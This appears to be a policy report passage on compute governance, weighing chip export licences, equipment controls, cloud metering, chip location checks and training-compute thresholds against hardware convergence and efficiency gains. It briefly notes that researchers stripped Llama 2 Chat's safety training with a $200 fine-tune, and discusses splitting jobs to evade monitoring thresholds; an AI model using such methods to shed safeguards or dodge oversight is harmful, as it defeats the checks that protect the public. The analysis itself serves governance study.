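If AI accelerators stopped being a recognisable class of chip, rules about selling particular chips would weaken most. Governments could still control the machines that make chips and impose legal duties on companies that train models, because neither requires telling an accelerator from a gaming card. Other changes could still make these measures ineffective.

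| Instrument | Merging of classes | Catching up with a fixed level | Spread of suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export licences | Fail unless they also cover consumer goods | Fail at today's limits but could continue at higher ones | Fail for any buyer the new makers will supply |
| Controls on chipmaking equipment | Survive, but affect all advanced chips | Weaken as older machines make good enough chips | Fail if the new makers have their own machines |
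| Duties on cloud providers | Survive for large customers | Miss work that people can do on their own computers | Survive at home but not abroad |
| Verification features in chips | Fail unless consumer chips have them too | Miss ordinary chips that lack them | Fail unless the new makers fit them |
| Duties triggered by training compute | Survive | Miss dangerous models trained below the threshold | Survive wherever the law can reach the developer |

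### Controls on chips and on the machines that make them

If gaming cards and accelerators became the same product, export officials would have to license both or neither. Ordinary chips are already hard to withhold. Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a comparison of today's controls with those of the Cold War, cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that found American chips at China's top nuclear weapons laboratory, decades after the United States banned sales to it. The laboratory had bought Intel Xeon and Nvidia GeForce RTX chips of types sold on Taobao, a Chinese shopping website.

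Licences also fail when a buyer can get a good chip elsewhere. One aim of allowing H200 sales to China was to keep Chinese companies using American chips. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, finds no sign that the policy has changed China's effort to replace American chips. The Chinese government has reportedly let some companies import foreign chips only if they also buy Chinese ones. Selling more American chips may therefore do little to stop the number of suppliers from growing.

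Controls on chipmaking equipment hold up best if the classes merge, because ASML's machines print advanced chips of every kind. They are weaker against the other two changes. Lind and Mastanduno report that SMIC has used older machines to make 7- and 5-nanometre chips. As AI needs less computing, such chips become good enough for more purposes. Huawei is also building a large research centre to develop its own lithography machines. The controls would fail if Huawei succeeded, but they would still work if China only built a new chip factory that needed Dutch machines.

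### Following the computing power after the sale

Duties based on metering cloud use would survive if AI chips stopped being distinct, because providers can meter any processor. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses, and for how long, for billing. They normally know little else about what the customer is doing. In the interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Heim gave the example of Netflix, which runs on Amazon's cloud even though the two compete in video, because it trusts that Amazon can't see what it is doing there.

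These duties also have weaknesses. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* points out that proposals to make data centres check customers' identities use a compute threshold to exempt small customers. If the threshold stops identifying dangerous work, so do the identity checks. The Cloud Security Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). A customer planning misuse could choose a provider that doesn't report. The bill's sponsors include John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he welcomed the compulsory rule on remote access that followed in November.

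Customers can also divide their work among providers. Experts consulted by Tang and Tran said that if someone could split a job across about ten clusters, officials might have to set the monitoring threshold ten times lower. The November rule's limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s, so a tenth of it would be about 76 H100s, or nine of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs. At that level, the rule would cover some universities and small companies. To detect a divided job, providers would also have to compare payment details, timing and patterns of use across accounts, most of which would belong to people doing nothing wrong.

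Features inside the chips could help officials find smuggled hardware. In a typical design, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply within 4 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 600 kilometres away. Network delays make the estimate rough. Tang and Tran describe early versions as accurate to a few hundred miles, which is enough to detect a chip in the wrong country but leaves the result ambiguous near a border.

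The Chip Security Act, which Congress is considering for the annual defence bill, would require checks on the location of exported accelerators. The Semiconductor Industry Association called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him they could track the chips. Nvidia has also developed software that shows which country some of its Blackwell chips are in, so the industry's objection is unconvincing for a rough check.

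The bill may not require even that much. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a March 2026 version that gives the government a year to impose the requirement and accepts "periodic on-site audits" as one way to meet it. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that owners who know when an inspector is coming can move chips in or out beforehand. The objection is sound, but surprise visits would fix the problem. However, neither inspections nor location signals would be practical for chips in every games PC.

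### How long does a fixed threshold last?

Duties triggered by training compute don't depend on the type of chip. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. California's law on frontier models applies above 10²⁶ operations.

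A fixed threshold nevertheless ages. Suppose a rule applies above *T*, and ordinary hardware now offers *c* and improves by a fraction *g* each year. After *t* years it offers *c*(1 + *g*)ᵗ. Setting this equal to *T* and taking logarithms gives

*t* = ln(*T*/*c*) / ln(1 + *g*)

If, for example, *T* is ten times *c* and hardware improves by 30 per cent a year, the threshold lasts about 8.8 years. If better software also cuts the operations needed for a given result to a third each year, 1 + *g* becomes 1.3 × 3, or 3.9, and *t* falls to about 1.7 years.

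After 1.7 years, people with ordinary hardware can get the result that worried lawmakers while using far fewer operations than the threshold, so the rule doesn't apply to them. The rule starts to cover people who use ordinary hardware at full capacity after 8.8 years, when that hardware can perform as many operations as the threshold.

Published rates lead to similar results. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling of hardware performance per dollar every two years, which is growth of 41 per cent a year. Estimates of software progress range from threefold to sixfold a year. The table shows how many years a tenfold gap would last.

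| Yearly hardware improvement | Hardware alone | Software three times as efficient each year | Software six times as efficient each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no limit | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 30% (illustration) | 8.8 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 41% | 6.6 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

The top row is closest to current conditions for gaming cards. An RTX 5090 now costs more than twice its launch price, so buyers get less computing for their money than they did in early 2025. Even if that continued, software improvements alone would close a tenfold gap in one to two years.

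The actual legal thresholds are further away. A hundred RTX 5090s, costing about $500,000 at recent prices, could perform 1.6 × 10²³ operations in a year if slow connections didn't reduce their output. The EU threshold is about 63 times as high and California's about 630 times. With hardware improving by 41 per cent a year, the same spending would reach them in about 12 and 19 years. If software also became three times as efficient each year, the same spending would be enough to match a model at today's EU threshold after about three years, and one at California's after about four and a half. Slow connections, small memories and companies keeping their best algorithms secret would all lengthen these times.

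Limits on single chips can become outdated more slowly, because better software doesn't change a chip's rating. Nvidia's top gaming card gained only about 11 per cent a year in total processing performance (TPP) between the RTX 4090 and the RTX 5090. If officials raised the main TPP limit from 4,800 to 21,000, gaming cards improving at that rate would take 11 years from the RTX 5090's release to reach it, or just over three years at 41 per cent a year. Nvidia can influence the rate, since it decides how much of its technology to put into these cards.

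### A temporary measure

Heim and his co-authors do not expect compute governance to work forever. Pilz and colleagues write that oversight of the largest spenders can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". If new dangers first appear in the most capable models, regulators can watch a few companies while everyone else prepares. In the 2023 interview, Heim said that the compute used by leading developers was doubling every six months, faster than other trends were reducing the amount needed.

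Epoch AI currently estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year, while the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold. These estimates no longer support that comparison, but the leading developers also benefit from better algorithms.

Wiblin and Harris thought it might take a decade or two before someone could train on a home computer what had once needed an AI supercomputer. The formula gives a slightly shorter time of five to eight years. One RTX 5090 could perform about 1.6 × 10²¹ operations in a year, and if current hardware and software trends continue, a single card of the same price would match today's 10²⁶-operation run between 2032 and 2035. This assumes that such a capable model could fit in the card's memory during training, which is far from certain.

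### Does training compute measure danger?

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that fixed thresholds are a mistake even while accelerators remain distinct, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data and training methods let small models outperform large ones, and models can gain ability from extra computation when they answer, which isn't counted as training compute. Researchers are also poor at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, and no government has explained why it chose a threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. Hooker also warns that vague rules for counting operations would let developers manipulate the total.

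One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion parameters that Llama-3 8B easily outperformed with 8 billion. This comparison overstates her point a little, because the laws count operations, not parameters. Falcon had about 22 times as many parameters, but it trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, while Llama-3 8B trained on about 15 trillion. At six operations per parameter per token, Falcon used about five times as much compute. The example still supports her point, but less strongly.

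Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, reply that a threshold should be used only to select models for further scrutiny. Tests of a model's abilities should then determine what precautions its developer must take. Compute suits the first step because a developer can estimate it before training and an outsider, such as a cloud company, can check it. A developer who cuts compute to avoid the rule will usually get a weaker model. The rule also spares small developers, since large amounts of compute are expensive. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute.

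This answers Hooker's criticism well for the most capable models, but not for a dangerous model that falls below the threshold and so never gets a closer look. *Small models, big threats* (2026) calculated the computing needed for harmful campaigns, including fake images, cloned voices and networks of false social media accounts, when they are run with models of under 30 billion parameters on a single accelerator. According to the paper, nobody has fully shown that models of this size are good enough, but the requirements will probably fall.

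People can also modify a finished model cheaply. In 2023 researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat by fine-tuning it on one GPU for $200. Ansari notes that such fine-tuning usually takes less than 1 per cent of the original training compute. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a small model on a large one's answers, to get similar ability with much less compute.

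EU law partly covers these cases. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that Article 51 of the AI Act also allows officials to classify a model by benchmarks and other indicators, so a developer can't avoid classification just by distilling a model to below 10²⁵ operations. But somebody has to test the small model first, and the threshold was supposed to save officials from testing every model.

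Some hardware researchers worry less about the thresholds than about the measurements behind them. They expect AI chips to diversify and want officials to track each design separately, including its performance in use. Groq's inference chips, for example, have no high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so they would score zero under a rule based only on HBM. Yet they read their built-in memory at 150 terabytes a second, several times the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's Rubin. Even on GPUs, training often uses only 35 to 50 per cent of peak speed, so two owners of the same chip can get quite different results.

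Closer tracking would make chip rules more accurate as long as AI chips keep diverging from PC parts. It would help little if the two merged, because officials could measure every chip perfectly and still not know which ones mattered for AI.

### What would it cost to control consumer hardware?

Governments could respond to a merger by extending their controls to PCs and gaming cards. They tried something similar through CoCom, a committee that the United States, Japan and most NATO countries used from 1949 to 1994 to restrict sales to the Soviet bloc. Lind and Mastanduno describe how CoCom's list of restricted exports, which was meant to be selective, kept growing. In 1976 a Pentagon task force recommended controlling know-how as well as products, and argued that even commercial computers should be controlled because they increased Soviet "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology.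 After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, American officials pressed their allies to restrict personal computers too.

Lind and Mastanduno conclude that broader controls are harder to enforce and strain alliances more. In 1981 the United States imposed sanctions on the Soviet Union over events in Poland, and these also applied to European companies supplying a gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to ignore the sanctions. A former American official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Netherlands agreed to restrict chipmaking technology only "under significant duress". That control covers a small number of very expensive machines. Allies would find it much harder to accept a request to stop selling gaming cards.

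Even so, CoCom may have bought some time. The official who ran the Pentagon's export controls estimated in 1978 that they had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. Lind and Mastanduno give more weight to the Soviet economy's failure to use the technology it obtained, and China is much better at using what it obtains. They think controls on scarce inputs work best in the short term, before the target adapts. Heim's position is similar, but Lind and Mastanduno expect a shorter delay.

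Enforcement would take far more work. In 2022 data-centre accelerators made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips, so requiring a licence for every high-end chip would have covered more than a hundred times as many chips as requiring one for accelerators alone. Shops can't investigate everyone who buys a graphics card the way an exporter can investigate a few dozen large customers.

The loss of privacy would be more serious. A location signal from a data-centre chip shows where a company keeps its equipment, while one from a laptop shows where its owner has been. To tell whether the owner was training an AI model, officials would also need records of what the computer was doing. Wiblin and Harris called it "both impractical and invasive" to track every dangerous collection of computing power once home computers were powerful enough to qualify.

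Lost sales are the easiest cost to measure. Nvidia earned $8.2 billion outside data centres, including from gaming cards, in the quarter to October 2026. It no longer expects any revenue from data-centre processors in China, so it has already borne much of the cost of controls on accelerators, but controls on gaming cards would put more sales at risk. Lind and Mastanduno report that American satellite makers' share of the world market fell from 63 to 41 per cent between 1998 and 2005 as foreign companies designed out American parts to avoid US restrictions. Other causes may have contributed, but a PC maker would have the same incentive to avoid American parts. Beijing could also retaliate. In July 2026 it denounced plans to add three chip measures to the US defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

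### Thresholds that move

The European Commission can change its threshold without a full vote of Parliament, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes, but whether to raise or lower it is less clear. Heim and Koessler see reasons to lower a threshold as algorithms improve, and to raise it if the models it covers prove harmless or if it covers too many small developers.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10²⁶. Regulators might struggle to oversee so many. In the same forecast, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date would cover only about 15 new models a year. Hooker similarly recommends a threshold that adjusts to a percentile of the models released each year, combined with an index of several risk measures.

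Such a threshold would keep regulators focused on the leaders, but it would rise every year, and models that once needed scrutiny would fall below it. A regulator worried about a fixed capability would have to lower the threshold instead. If software becomes three times as efficient each year, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to 10²³ in a little over six years. About 63 of today's gaming cards could perform 10²³ operations in a year, so the rule would apply to small businesses and some hobbyists.

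Specialised thresholds can reduce this problem. The US executive order of 2023 set a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences and 10²⁶ for other models. A low threshold is easier to justify when it applies only to models in one dangerous subject.

### Large developers and wide access

Governments could also regulate companies by size. California already reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Pilz and colleagues suggest requiring large developers to test their models for dangerous abilities and monitoring models in wide use. Heim and Koessler consider combining compute with the number of users, although nobody knows that number before a model's release. These rules would work the same way if developers trained on racks of gaming cards, but the rules would miss a small laboratory with an unusually efficient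 method or a foreign company with no business in the country.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends combining compute thresholds, limits on what users can ask a model to do, and identity checks for cloud access. It argues that getting round all three at once is much harder than getting round one. This is true of models that stay on their developers' servers. But someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home avoids all three, because they need no training run, no account with the developer and no cloud provider.

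Once ordinary hardware can run a dangerous model, governments will have to limit the harm in other ways. Pilz and colleagues stress the period between when a large developer discovers a dangerous ability and when others gain it. Developers could use that time to warn governments and build defences, for instance by having their best model find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. The period may be short, since open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about four months on average.

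Heim and Wiblin discussed a future in which governments rely on superior AI systems to detect and stop attacks by weaker ones. People would be too slow to take part, and both found the prospect more terrifying than reassuring. Heim also thought that defence might involve more human work, and that most people would not want to do harm.

Better models may not help enough in biology, where an attacker could have a lasting advantage, so governments would also need measures outside computing, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Pilz and colleagues recommend that governments act early to slow the spread of abilities that strongly favour attackers. For an open-weight model, that means acting before its developer publishes the parameters, because nobody can recall them afterwards.
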